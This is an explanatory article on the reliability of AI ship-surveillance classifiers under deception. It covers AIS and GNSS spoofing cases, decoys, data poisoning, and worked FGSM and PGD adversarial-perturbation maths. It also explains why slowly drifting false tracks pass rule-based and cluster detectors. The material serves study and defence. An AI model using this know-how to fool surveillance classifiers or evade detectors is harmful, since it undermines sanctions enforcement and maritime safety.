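# How far AI ship-surveillance classifiers can be trusted when signals are faked

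## How ships are watched and how a classifier can be fooled

Maritime surveillance means finding ships, working out what they are and following what they do. Navies and coastguards do it for defence and safety, sanctions offices look for cargoes that breach embargoes, and fisheries agencies look for boats fishing without a licence. There is too much traffic for people to check by eye. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) reports that receivers along the US coast logged about 222 million ship broadcasts from 33,635 vessels in January 2024. Agencies therefore use classifiers for much of the first sorting. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a radar image or a track on a chart, to a class, such as tanker or fishing vessel, usually with a confidence score.

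Almost all the data a ship-surveillance classifier uses originates on the observed ship, and the people who run that ship sometimes want it misidentified. A crew can broadcast a false position, or someone else can float a decoy that returns the echo of a larger vessel. How far an agency can rely on the classifier's output then depends on which signals the deceiver controls and whether any evidence the deceiver can't control contradicts them.

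### What each sensor records and who controls it

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which a ship reports its own identity number, type, position, course, speed and dimensions. It was designed to help ships avoid each other and has essentially no security, so nothing in a message proves who sent it. The position comes from a receiver for satellite navigation (GNSS, the family of systems that includes GPS), while details such as the name and ship type are typed in by hand. International rules require AIS on all passenger ships and on other ships above a certain gross tonnage, which is a measure of internal volume. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue et al., 2026) summarises the threshold as 300 on international voyages and 500 otherwise. Even so, the crew controls what the ship broadcasts and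 whether it broadcasts at all.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), usually on a satellite, forms images from radar echoes. It works at night and through cloud, and a steel hull reflects the pulses whether or not the crew cooperates. The image doesn't show the ship's name, and it can be coarse. At 10 metres per pixel, a 250-metre tanker is a streak about 25 pixels long. An owner can alter the echo somewhat by changing the ship's structure or what lies on deck or floats alongside, but has much less control over it than over AIS.

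Cameras record reflected light, or heat if they are infrared. At close range and with no cloud in the way, they show deck fittings and sometimes a painted name, both of which the owner can repaint.

Passive sonar picks up the sound a vessel makes, while active sonar sends out a pulse and analyses the echo (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, 2024). Propellers and engines make noise whenever a ship is under way. The crew can alter that noise, for instance by slowing down, and a loudspeaker in the water can add to it.

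Satellites in low orbit also intercept emissions from ships' communication equipment and navigation radars and locate their sources. According to Grimm and colleagues, one commercial operator states an accuracy of about one kilometre under optimal conditions, with roughly three hours between passes. Features of the signal may let an analyst recognise the same emitter again, but they do not reveal which ship carries it. A ship with several transmitters running can also produce several detections. A crew could switch its radar off, but doing so in busy water at night is dangerous.

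The declared signal is the most informative and the easiest to falsify. Echoes, engine noise and radar pulses are harder to fake, but they don't include the ship's name. Agencies combine the two kinds of signal, and the name in the combined record usually comes from AIS.

### One tanker from echo to alert

Suppose a tanker 250 metres long, with a gross tonnage of 60,000, crosses a strait while a SAR satellite passes overhead. The system built by Paltrinieri and colleagues is a recent example of what can happen to the tanker's radar echo.

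1. Detection: a neural network searches the image for ships and draws a box around each one. A decoy enters the chain here, and so does any tampering with the image file.
2. Classification and measurement: the same network assigns each box to a class and estimates the ship's length and width. A second model then looks up vessels of similar size and class and infers the tonnage from theirs. A change computed to mislead the network can do its damage at this step. So can a plain gap in the training data. The system has three classes (general cargo, bulk carrier and fishing vessel), so the tanker has to come out as one of them.
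3. Matching: the software searches the AIS records for a ship that fits the estimates. False broadcasts and false navigation fixes enter here.
4. Alert: if the estimated tonnage obliges the ship to carry AIS and no broadcast fits, the system flags a possible dark vessel, meaning one that has switched its AIS off.

False input at the matching step can make the system miss a suspicious ship or flag an innocent one. If the tanker broadcasts the identity of another ship that fits the estimates, the system matches the echo to that identity and raises no alert. If somebody ashore transmits false navigation signals across the strait, the AIS position of an honest tanker jumps miles from its echo, and the system may flag it.

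### How often the chain errs when nobody cheats

To measure any of this, researchers need ground truth, meaning the facts they use to train a model and score its answers. Ideally, these facts come from a source independent of the model and its inputs. The usual scores are then simple counts. For example, among 1,000 ships, 50 of which are tankers, a classifier might label 60 as tankers and be right about 45 of them.

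- Precision is the share of those labels that are right: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of real tankers that the classifier finds: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, here about 82%. It is low whenever either of them is low.

The classifier in this example is 98% accurate, since it mislabels only 20 ships. That figure overstates how well it identifies tankers, because most ships are not tankers. When the label is an alert, precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it falls when whatever the alert is meant to detect is rare.

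The model computes its confidence score from a single input, without comparing its answer to any ground truth. A score of 0.97 means a 97% chance of being right only if someone has checked that predictions with that score are right about 97% of the time on similar inputs.

On HRSID, a public collection of SAR images with a resolution of 0.5 to 3 metres, Paltrinieri and colleagues report an F1 of 85.7% for detection. On their own small set of images at 10-metre resolution, F1 fell to 79.55% and the average error in estimated length rose from 7.57% to 18.12%. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. The tonnage model was off by 14.36% on average when given a ship's true length and width, but by 58.45% when given the network's estimates of them. This hardly matters for a 60,000-tonnage tanker, since any plausible estimate is far above the threshold for carrying AIS. But a freighter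 of 400 gross tonnage, misjudged by 58.45%, would be estimated at about 170 or 630. On an international voyage, the lower estimate would wrongly exempt it from carrying AIS.

Matching radio detections to ship tracks also introduces errors. Grimm and colleagues tested ways to match single detections to the AIS tracks of cargo ships on the US coast. When a detection had more than one candidate ship, a simple rule that picks the nearest track, weighted by time, was right about 90% of the time. A more complex probabilistic model was right 78% of the time in its first version, which favoured long tracks and ships that barely moved, and 86% in an improved version.

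Real performance is probably worse than that, because the radio detections were synthetic. The commercial operators do not make their data public, so the researchers cut AIS tracks wherever a gap exceeded about nine minutes, then displaced each position by a random error averaging a kilometre. The AIS track was therefore also the ground truth. If a ship in the archive had broadcast a false position, the synthetic detection would have been placed near that false position, and the match would have counted as correct. This is a reasonable way to test a matching rule, but it does not measure how well the rule works on ships that broadcast false positions.

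### Five deceptions, and two things that resemble them

People use "spoofing" for at least five different things.

| Kind | What someone falsifies | What happens to the tanker's record |
|---|---|---|
| False declaration (AIS spoofing) | The AIS message itself | The tanker appears under another identity, or in another place |
| GNSS spoofing | The navigation signal that reaches an honest ship | An honest crew broadcasts a wrong position |
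| Decoy | An object or transmitter with the signature of a different vessel | A tanker appears where there is none |
| Adversarial perturbation | The input, through a change computed to make a particular model err | The model errs where a person looking at the same data often would not |
| Data poisoning | The examples or labels used in training | The model has learned the error before the tanker sails |

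False declaration and GNSS spoofing can leave identical traces in an AIS archive, with opposite implications for the crew. A master who hides a port call, as tankers visiting Russian ports did according to a Finnish Coast Guard report of late 2024, knows the true position. A master under GNSS spoofing may not. Civil navigation signals have public formats, which is why forgery is possible. Europe's Galileo system has signed its open navigation data since July 2025, so that receivers built to check the signature can tell real data from forged, but this does nothing for a ship whose receiver lacks the feature. (AIS spoofing also includes messages that a third party transmits in a ship's name, in which case the crew is innocent again.)

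Decoys and adversarial perturbations both cause a classifier to assign the wrong class. A good decoy would also mislead a human analyst, because its signature really is that of another vessel. A perturbation exploits the way a particular model weighs its input, so retraining may help against it. Retraining does not help against a false broadcast or a convincing decoy, because the model is already reading the signal correctly, and somebody has to check the result against another source.

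Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. At sea, an attacker doesn't need to break into a system to do this, because many training labels come from AIS and a false broadcast can end up among them. The definition only covers deliberate attempts to corrupt the training. If a ship is mislabelled because its owner sent a false broadcast to hide from a coastguard, the effect on the model is much the same, but it doesn't count as data poisoning.

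The table excludes going dark because a crew that stops broadcasting leaves a gap in the record, not a false signal. Gaps also often have ordinary causes. Class A AIS equipment should transmit every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor, yet the most common average interval in the cargo tracks that Grimm and colleagues examined was 150 to 180 seconds, possibly because reception was patchy or the archive had been thinned. Many tracks averaged more than ten minutes. Poor data, faulty equipment or deliberate switching-off could explain long intervals, and their length alone does not show which is responsible.

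A classifier can make mistakes without anyone trying to fool it. For sonar, Aubard and colleagues list several sources of error: the system's own noise, echoes that arrive by several paths, interference from other sonars, marine life, and the speckle inherent in sonar images. A model trained on one brand of sonar can also make mistakes when used with another. An investigator who finds a wrong label should probably suspect these ordinary causes first.

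### How to compute a small change that flips the class

Adversarial perturbations are the least intuitive of the five, and they have the most mathematics behind them. Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the model's answer for input $x$ is far from the true class $y$. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way, holding the parameters fixed and changing the input so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

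$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss changes as each input number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far any single input number may move.

A classifier with two features is enough to see it work. Let $x_1$ be how elongated an echo is and $x_2$ how bright it is, both scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier (with invented weights) computes

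$$s = 4x_1 - 3x_2 - 0.6$$

and answers "tanker" if $s$ is positive and "fishing vessel" if it is negative. Its confidence in "tanker" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A real tanker has $x = (0.60, 0.50)$, so $s = 2.4 - 1.5 - 0.6 = 0.3$, and the classifier answers "tanker" with 57% confidence.

With the standard logistic loss for a true tanker, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient at this point is about $(-1.70, +1.28)$, and its sign is $(-1, +1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the new input is $x' = (0.55, 0.55)$. Now $s = 2.2 - 1.65 - 0.6 = -0.05$, and the answer is "fishing vessel". Each feature moved by only a twentieth of its range. Of the four ways to move both features by 0.05, only this one changes the answer. The other three leave $s$ at 0.25, 0.35 and 0.65, all still "tanker".

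This tanker was already close to the boundary, but an image has so many features that even a clear case can flip. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 10,000 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.01, the shift is 5, enough to turn 92% confidence in the right class into 92% confidence in the wrong one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can cope well with noise and still be fooled by changes chosen to push the score in one direction.

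"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a simple model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This setting changes each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is a large change, though people can still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of such images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A high confidence score is therefore no evidence that the input is free of tampering.

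Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step, $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if a step leaves $S$. On the toy classifier, steps of 0.02 would shift each feature by a total of 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.06, which $\Pi$ reduces to 0.05. The result is the same as FGSM's because a linear model has the same gradient sign everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so several small steps usually cause a larger error than one large step.

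### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. An attack made with that knowledge is white-box, and one made without it is black-box. NIST treats white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks as the more practical kind. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly and learn from its answers, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. The attacker can also train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope it also fools the target model. A ship owner can rarely query a coastguard's classifier, but could more plausibly train a substitute because research groups publish SAR datasets and code.

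How much the missing knowledge costs the attacker depends on how close the substitute is. Mądry and colleagues measured this on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with a network that they had already trained to resist PGD:

| Attack | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
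| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a version with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The last attack barely registers. It would be a mistake to read the white-box figure as a forecast of what a smuggler will achieve.

The attacker's access to the data matters at least as much. A digital attack alters data already inside the computer, while a physical attack alters the world and must still work after the sensor has recorded it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of altered traffic signs, says physical changes usually have to be substantially larger than digital ones because distance, angle and light weaken their effect. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a review from the same field, describes two stages at which the pattern can degrade. Printers and paints reproduce the computed pattern imperfectly, and the sensor can then lose more of it when turning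 the object back into data. For a ship under SAR, the second stage includes the sea's motion and all the processing that turns echoes into an image. Most published results on FGSM and PGD, including every figure above, are for digital attacks. An outsider who wanted to use such an attack on a coastguard's radar images would need access to the coastguard's computers, and someone with that access has easier options.

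Some evidence suggests that real attackers do not use gradients. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, using techniques that required no optimisation.

### Why accuracy on a random test set does not carry over

Developers normally hold back a random part of their data and report the model's accuracy on it. This estimates how often the model will be right on further inputs drawn from the same source in the same way. In the notation above, it concerns an average over inputs, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x, y)]$. Against someone who chooses the input, the relevant quantity is the one Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of their analysis:

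$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

This second number takes the worst change the attacker can make for each ship, then averages the results. A low error rate on ordinary inputs puts no useful limit on it. The model that told 3s from 7s misclassified only 1.6% of ordinary images, yet an attacker could alter nearly every image enough to cause an error. Random testing seldom finds such errors, just as a random pick in the toy example would probably land on one of the three harmless combinations, but an attacker deliberately looks for the harmful one.

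Most vessels in a test set have no reason to deceive anyone, so the average also reveals little about the few that do, which matter most to an agency. A classifier could misidentify every disguised tanker and still score 99% by getting every honest bulk carrier right.

Training and testing a classifier against known attacks helps, but it can still fail against stronger ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained this way had no robustness against PGD, a stronger attack. NIST describes a pattern in which researchers publish defences tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then break them. It recommends testing against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Training for robustness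 also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a classifier trained this way is likely to make more mistakes about honest ships.

The true accuracy of a deployed ship classifier lies somewhere between its random-test accuracy and its white-box worst case, depending on what $S$ contains for that sensor. In the image experiments, $S$ is small because the attacker wants a human viewer to notice nothing. A crew that falsifies AIS doesn't have this constraint and can send any identity and position the message format allows. Its main risk is that an echo or a radio fix from somewhere else will contradict the message.

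## False positions and identities in ships' own broadcasts

Someone can send a false AIS message without access to a coastguard's computers or knowledge of its classifier. Receivers pick it up like any other message, and every model that later uses the archive treats it as an observation of a ship. The chance of detecting it depends on its contents and how well it fits earlier messages.

### What a ship broadcasts

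In *AIS Spoofing*, a tutorial for researchers, Kessler and Zorri count 27 types of AIS message, but a surveillance system gets most of what it needs from two of them. Ships send position reports every few seconds and a separate report with their identity and voyage details every six minutes. Both reports include the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number that is assigned to the radio and can change when the ship changes owner. Receiving software uses the MMSI to join the two reports into one record. The identity report also includes the IMO number, which stays with the ship for life.

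| Field | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Position, speed over ground, course over ground | The ship's satellite navigation receiver |
| Heading, rate of turn | The compass and a turn sensor |
| Status, such as under way or at anchor | The crew sets it by hand |
| MMSI, IMO number, name, ship type, dimensions | Someone enters them when setting up the equipment |
| Draught, destination, estimated time of arrival | The crew types them in for each voyage |

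Course over ground is the direction the ship moves, while heading is the direction its bow points. GNSS spoofing alters the position, speed and course but normally does not affect the compass, whereas a false declaration can alter every field.

AIS messages carry no digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so a receiver can't check who sent them. Position reports contain no date, only the second within the minute. Kessler and Zorri show a chart display of ships off Florida in April 2024. Two of the dozen or so ships are replays of tracks from early 2021, and nobody could pick them out from the display alone.

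Signatures would make it harder for one ship to pose as another. They would do much less to stop a crew from lying about their ship's position, because the crew could sign the false message with the ship's real key.

### Warships that stayed in port

In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen sailing from Odessa to Sevastopol, close to a Russian naval base in Crimea. Photographs and other evidence showed both ships docked in Odessa at the time. Kessler and Zorri point out that the track was also remarkably straight, whereas a real ship's heading changes constantly.

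The crews knew where they were, so the false track could only mislead people who relied on AIS data. Kessler and Zorri do not name a sender. From the place and timing, they guess that the aim may have been to put pressure on NATO, or to give the Russian public "proof" of NATO aggression, perhaps as a pretext for the later invasion of Ukraine.

Warships are not required to broadcast and generally do not, which helps a forger because no genuine message contradicts the false one. In an earlier case, false tracks showed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other British, Dutch and Belgian warships in St George's Channel, heading for the Irish Sea. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, two organisations that monitor ships by satellite, checked images of the area and found none of the six.

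### Tankers that lie about themselves

In the tanker cases, the people operating the ship are suspected of faking its signals. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) follows the New Konk, a tanker that supplies North Korea with oil in breach of UN sanctions. In April 2023 it stopped broadcasting in the East China Sea. Ten days later its AIS signal reappeared off southern China, though the researchers say the ship had never left its original location. They publish a satellite image, dated 8 April, of the ship in Sansha Bay, on China's east coast. The false position kept anyone enforcing the sanctions from seeing that the ship was preparing for another delivery.

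The ten-day gap between broadcasts made the false position harder to detect. A ship making 10 knots covers 2,400 nautical miles in that time, so software that compared the positions before and after the gap would not have flagged the distance as impossible.

The New Konk had also used other ships' identities. It dropped its own IMO and MMSI numbers in October 2019, and in 2020 it was transmitting the MMSI of another tanker, the Mouson 328. UN investigators identified it from satellite imagery, which showed that the ship broadcasting as the Mouson 328 had the New Konk's shape and dimensions. The real Mouson 328 had meanwhile registered under a new number, so the two ships did not appear under the same identity.

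On 27 August 2026, the Russian tanker Pirop broadcast one position near the Bosphorus and another about 800 km away off the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case, based on the work of Ollie Ballinger, who tracks such ships at University College London. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea used identical devices to send false coordinates, and six of them broadcast two positions at once.

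Türkiye requires ships in the strait to transmit their location, so some tankers briefly switched on their genuine AIS for the passage while a second, frozen position near the entrance was still being broadcast. LB.ua does not say which of Pirop's two positions was real.

The reports were recognizable as false because they were too constant. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), which reposts an account from the Korean newspaper Chosun, explains that waves and currents move even an anchored ship, so its coordinates should shift slightly. These tankers repeated exactly the same coordinates, with the time fixed at 08:13 UTC. An ordinary position report doesn't contain the hour, and neither account explains where the 08:13 came from. The repetition across several ships suggests shared equipment, and Ballinger raises the possibility of coordination.

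The motive is less certain. Ukraine claimed in late September to have hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks, and both accounts suggest that the tankers were hiding from its drones. That explanation fits the timing, but false positions can mislead sanctions officials as well as drone operators.

### Honest ships that jump together

GNSS spoofing can shift the reported positions of many ships at once. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, found signs of this in several seas. On 9–11 January 2026, ships sailing east through the Baltic reported normal-looking positions until they passed the Danish island of Bornholm, when the positions jumped to the area around Kaliningrad. Reported positions were unstable across a wide corridor from Bornholm to Estonia. Near St Petersburg, they typically jumped about 50 km north or south, and an area of roughly 1,250 square kilometres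 had no reported positions for three days, though poor radio reception could also explain that gap.

In the Black Sea, ships' reported positions jumped to Novorossiysk and Sevastopol. Ships in Haifa harbour often appeared near Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan. Winkel and colleagues do not say who transmitted the false signals, because AIS data can't show this.

Similar problems appeared in the Gulf, where tracking data showed the oil tanker Front Tyne moving over land in June 2025, according to a Reuters report on Marine Link. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports that Pole Star Defense, a company that sells ship tracking, counted 266,119 gaps in AIS coverage worldwide between January and May 2026, including 19,968 in the Arabian Sea and Persian Gulf. Jamming, which drowns out navigation signals without forging them, may have caused some of these gaps, but the figure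 does not show how many ships appeared in false positions.

Georgia Tech researchers studied 367,000 ships and identified 22 GPS spoofing hot spots worldwide (RNTF, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots*, 2026).

GPS interference can shift the reported position even of a ship known for manipulating its own signals. The tanker Pate belongs to the shadow fleet, the loose collection of tankers that carry sanctioned oil, and several countries have sanctioned it for carrying Russian oil. In June 2026 its track began to jump about after it entered the Baltic. The Insider's *Russian electronic warfare disrupts navigation on one of its own "shadow fleet" tankers* cites an open-source analyst who suspected GPS interference of the kind that regularly occurs near Kaliningrad. Ukrainian intelligence says the ship has switched off its AIS and manipulated its navigation systems near the port of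 Ust-Luga. An investigator who knew that history could easily have read the June track as further manipulation by the ship.

A Ukrainian navy spokesman, quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Ramps Up GPS Spoofing to Conceal Movements of Shadow Fleet*, says that Russia uses GPS spoofing to hide its tankers. He speaks for a party to the war, but if he is right, a tanker's crew could benefit from a false position it did not fake.

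When a ship around Kaliningrad or Haifa broadcasts an AIS position that doesn't match its place in a satellite image, its receiver may only have picked up a false signal. This weakens the common inference that a mismatch means the ship is faking its position. Eve Lu, for example, describes in *Scientific American* how analysts make this comparison for tankers, and concludes from any mismatch that the ship is "almost certainly spoofing".

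### Rules that catch false tracks

The simplest detectors are fixed rules. One such rule calculates a ship's speed from the distance and time between two reports, and flags any speed the ship could not reach. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Understanding AIS Spoofing* gives the example of the Shanaye Queen, a large oil tanker that seemed to cover nearly 200 nautical miles in under 10 hours in July 2023 before anchoring off Karachi. Its apparent speed was about 20 knots, which is too fast for such a tanker but ordinary for a fast ferry. A rule with a single 40-knot limit for all ships would miss the jump. It would also flag nothing over the next 16 days, when the tanker's AIS showed it at anchor.

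Another rule flags positions on land. It would have flagged Front Tyne and the sanctioned tanker Xi Wang Mu, which, according to the same Marine Link report, appeared to be at a Hindu temple in India when it spoofed its location. The rule can't distinguish interference from a false declaration.

Software can also look for one identity in two places. Because receivers join reports by MMSI, Pirop's two transmissions would merge into a single track that jumps 800 km back and forth, which implies a speed of 80 km per second if reports are ten seconds apart. This check fails when the identity's real owner is not transmitting or no longer exists, as with the warships and the Mouson 328. In January 2026 a tanker passed through the English Channel broadcasting the IMO number of a ship that had been scrapped or struck off the register, as an analyst explains in RUSI's *‘Zombie’ oil tanker sails in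 Channel as fears of Russian retaliation grow* (2026). Only checking the number against the ship registers would catch that.

Transmitters can also share an identity number without any intent to deceive. Winkel and colleagues found that some share placeholder numbers ending in 000000 or 999999, with labels such as "NATO SHIP". When two transmitters with the same number are on opposite sides of an ocean, they look like one vessel moving impossibly fast.

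Published counts of spoofing rely on detection methods with these weaknesses. Pole Star's figures, as ExecutiveBiz reports them, include 280,123 incidents, of which 195,200 involve a fixed false location and 74,313 an invalid or implausible identity number. The daily average rose from under 200 between 2022 and mid-2024 to regularly more than 400 by 2026. Pirop broadcast a fixed false location, but so does an honest ship in Haifa harbour when its receiver places it at a Jordanian airport. The rise is probably real, since much other evidence points the same way, but it doesn't show how many crews lied.

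### Looking for ships that jump together

SeaSpoofFinder, built by Winkel and colleagues, adds a test for clusters. It uses data from aisstream.io, which collects AIS messages from land stations with a typical range of about 200 km. The researchers chose this service because some other providers remove implausible positions, which a spoofing detector needs. They began collecting data in mid-December 2025 and wrote up the results two months later.

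The first stage looks at each ship separately. For positions $R_{t-1}$ and $R_t$, it computes the jump and the implied speed

$$\Delta\rho = |R_t - R_{t-1}|, \qquad \Delta v = \Delta\rho/\Delta t$$

and keeps the event only if both exceed set limits. It then throws out jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, since an error in a single coordinate could cause them, along with zero coordinates, invalid time values and placeholder identities. What remains is a "potential spoofing event".

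The distance limit filters out false speeds caused by network delays. Without a full timestamp in the message, the software has to use the report's arrival time. Suppose a ship at 15 knots sends two reports ten minutes apart, but a network delay causes them to arrive ten seconds apart. The ship has moved 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km), but its implied speed is 900 knots. A minimum jump of, say, 10 km would exclude this case.

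The second stage compares ships in pairs. An event becomes a "final potential spoofing event" if at least two ships jump from the same area, typically within 10 km of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. Two large ships can't occupy the same 10 metres of water, but their receivers can report the same position if they pick up the same false signal. The software also runs the comparison with the start and end points swapped, because either position could be false.

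This requirement excludes any ship whose reported position jumps alone, so the tool would miss the New Konk by design. It could also mistake the Black Sea tankers' deliberately false positions for outside interference, since two tankers that passed near each other while sending the same frozen coordinates would meet both conditions.

The tool made the opposite error in Amsterdam, where it found many final events in a pattern that seemed to recur daily. Some ships' reported positions briefly jumped as far as Africa. Winkel and colleagues attribute at least part of this to faulty data. One recurrent fault abruptly returns a ship's reported position to the port it left, and when this happens to several ships from the same area, they pass the cluster test. The researchers describe their results as preliminary and recommend that a person review the output. They had no list of confirmed spoofing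 events, so they could not measure the tool's precision or recall.

The shape of a track is an even less reliable clue. Around Kaliningrad and Novorossiysk, Winkel and colleagues found smooth, regular circles shared by several ships at once, which they interpreted as spoofing. Near Haifa they found irregular circles, usually with one ship on each, which they interpreted as fishing or manoeuvring. In text reposted on Sea and Job, however, the analytics company Windward calls irregular circles a telltale sign that a gas tanker, apparently anchored in the Gulf of Finland in October 2025, was hiding a visit to Ust-Luga. Windward may well have been right, because it also had satellite imagery to check the position against. But the circles add little evidence, since an anchored ship naturally swings around its anchor.

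### When course and heading disagree

A rule can also give wrong results because it ignores how ships move. *Seen But Not Stopped*, an article in the McGill International Review, examines the tanker Monique, which was broadcasting a course of 271° and a heading of 8° on 12 March 2026. The article treats such a large discrepancy as a common sign of spoofing.

A false navigation signal can make a ship's course and heading differ, because course comes from satellite navigation and heading from the compass. But the gap of 97° means only that the ship was pointing almost due north and moving west. A tanker drifting west on a current with its engine stopped would broadcast the same values with every instrument working.

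An anchored ship's reported course is close to meaningless. A ship that shifts at 0.2 knots moves about one metre in ten seconds, less than the usual error of a satellite fix, so its reported course can point in any direction. If the course were completely random, it would differ from the heading by more than 30° 83% of the time. A rule that flags differences above 30° would then flag most genuine reports from anchored ships.

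The article doesn't give Monique's speed, which is needed to judge the gap. A ship making 10 knots through the water with a 2-knot current across its path has a gap of about 11°. A 97° gap at that speed would be very hard to explain without faked signals, so the rule becomes useful once it ignores slow ships.

MIR Online has other reasons to suspect Monique. The tanker had changed its name several times, the United States had sanctioned it, and in March it was still broadcasting Singapore as its destination, with an arrival date of 18 January. The old date may just mean that nobody updated the field. The name changes and sanctions are good reasons to look at the ship more closely, but they don't show where it was on 12 March.

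### What a learned model adds

A learned detector replaces the fixed limits with patterns from past traffic. In one common design, the model studies many recorded tracks and learns to predict a ship's next report from its recent ones. Its anomaly score for a new report $x_t$ is

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is high when the model considers the report improbable. Such a model could learn that 20 knots is normal for a ferry and wrong for a large tanker, and so catch the Shanaye Queen's jump where a general speed limit would not. It could also learn that ships seldom stop in a particular lane.

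An improbable report may still be true. The model gives a high anomaly score to a ship that turns back to rescue someone, and a low score to a false track that resembles ordinary traffic. The training archive also contains false tracks. If ships near Kaliningrad appear to sail in circles for months, the model may learn to treat circles there as normal.

Developers can instead train a classifier on tracks labelled as true or false, but confirmed false tracks are scarce. A model trained on labels from rules will mostly learn to reproduce those rules, while labels from investigations leave out undetected deceptions. Kessler and Zorri discuss machine learning mainly as a direction for future research. They want detection in near real time because a crude false track can do its damage before anyone has studied it.

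### Why a slow false track gets through

Rules of this kind mostly test whether each report is compatible with the one before. Let the true position be $p_t$ and the broadcast position $q_t = p_t + d_t$, where $d_t$ is the displacement. The speed rule sees

$$\frac{|q_t - q_{t-1}|}{\Delta t} \le \frac{|p_t - p_{t-1}|}{\Delta t} + \frac{|d_t - d_{t-1}|}{\Delta t}$$

If the displacement is constant, the false track has exactly the speed of the real one. If the displacement grows at half a knot, the implied speed rises by at most half a knot, so no single step looks wrong, but after 12 hours the position is off by 6 nautical miles. A false track also passes the tests for land, duplicates and clusters if it stays at sea, uses the ship's own identity, and no neighbouring ships jump with it.

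A false position only a few kilometres from the real one can hide what a ship is doing. In September 2023, two tankers lay side by side off southern Greece while one pumped oil to the other. The Japan Times' *Fake coordinates and tanker tricks expose shadowy Russian oil trade* (2023) puts the real and broadcast locations just over 6 km apart, which was enough to remove the transfer from the tracking record.

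A false track is even less conspicuous when it shows a ship idling. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes a tanker that seemed to drift off Guyana for more than a month in late 2025. SkyTruth concludes that the ship's broadcast position was probably false from 27 October to 8 December, and a published image shows it at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November. Lloyd's List found 11 cases in the Sea of Japan since December 2024, involving seven tankers, in which false tracks showed the ships sailing around the area while they loaded at Russian ports. The ships had sailed into the area before the false tracks began, so those tracks started in a believable place.

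Crews sometimes give away a false position by broadcasting the ship's real destination. The tanker Kapitan Schemilkin broadcast positions in Greek waters in 2022 while it was at a mooring near Malta and later at a power plant in Northern Cyprus. Its AIS messages also at times gave Malta and Northern Cyprus as its destinations, according to STL.News' *How a Russian oil tanker tried to conceal its location*, a repost of a Financial Times article. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked on the case, said false tracks were generally becoming more realistic.

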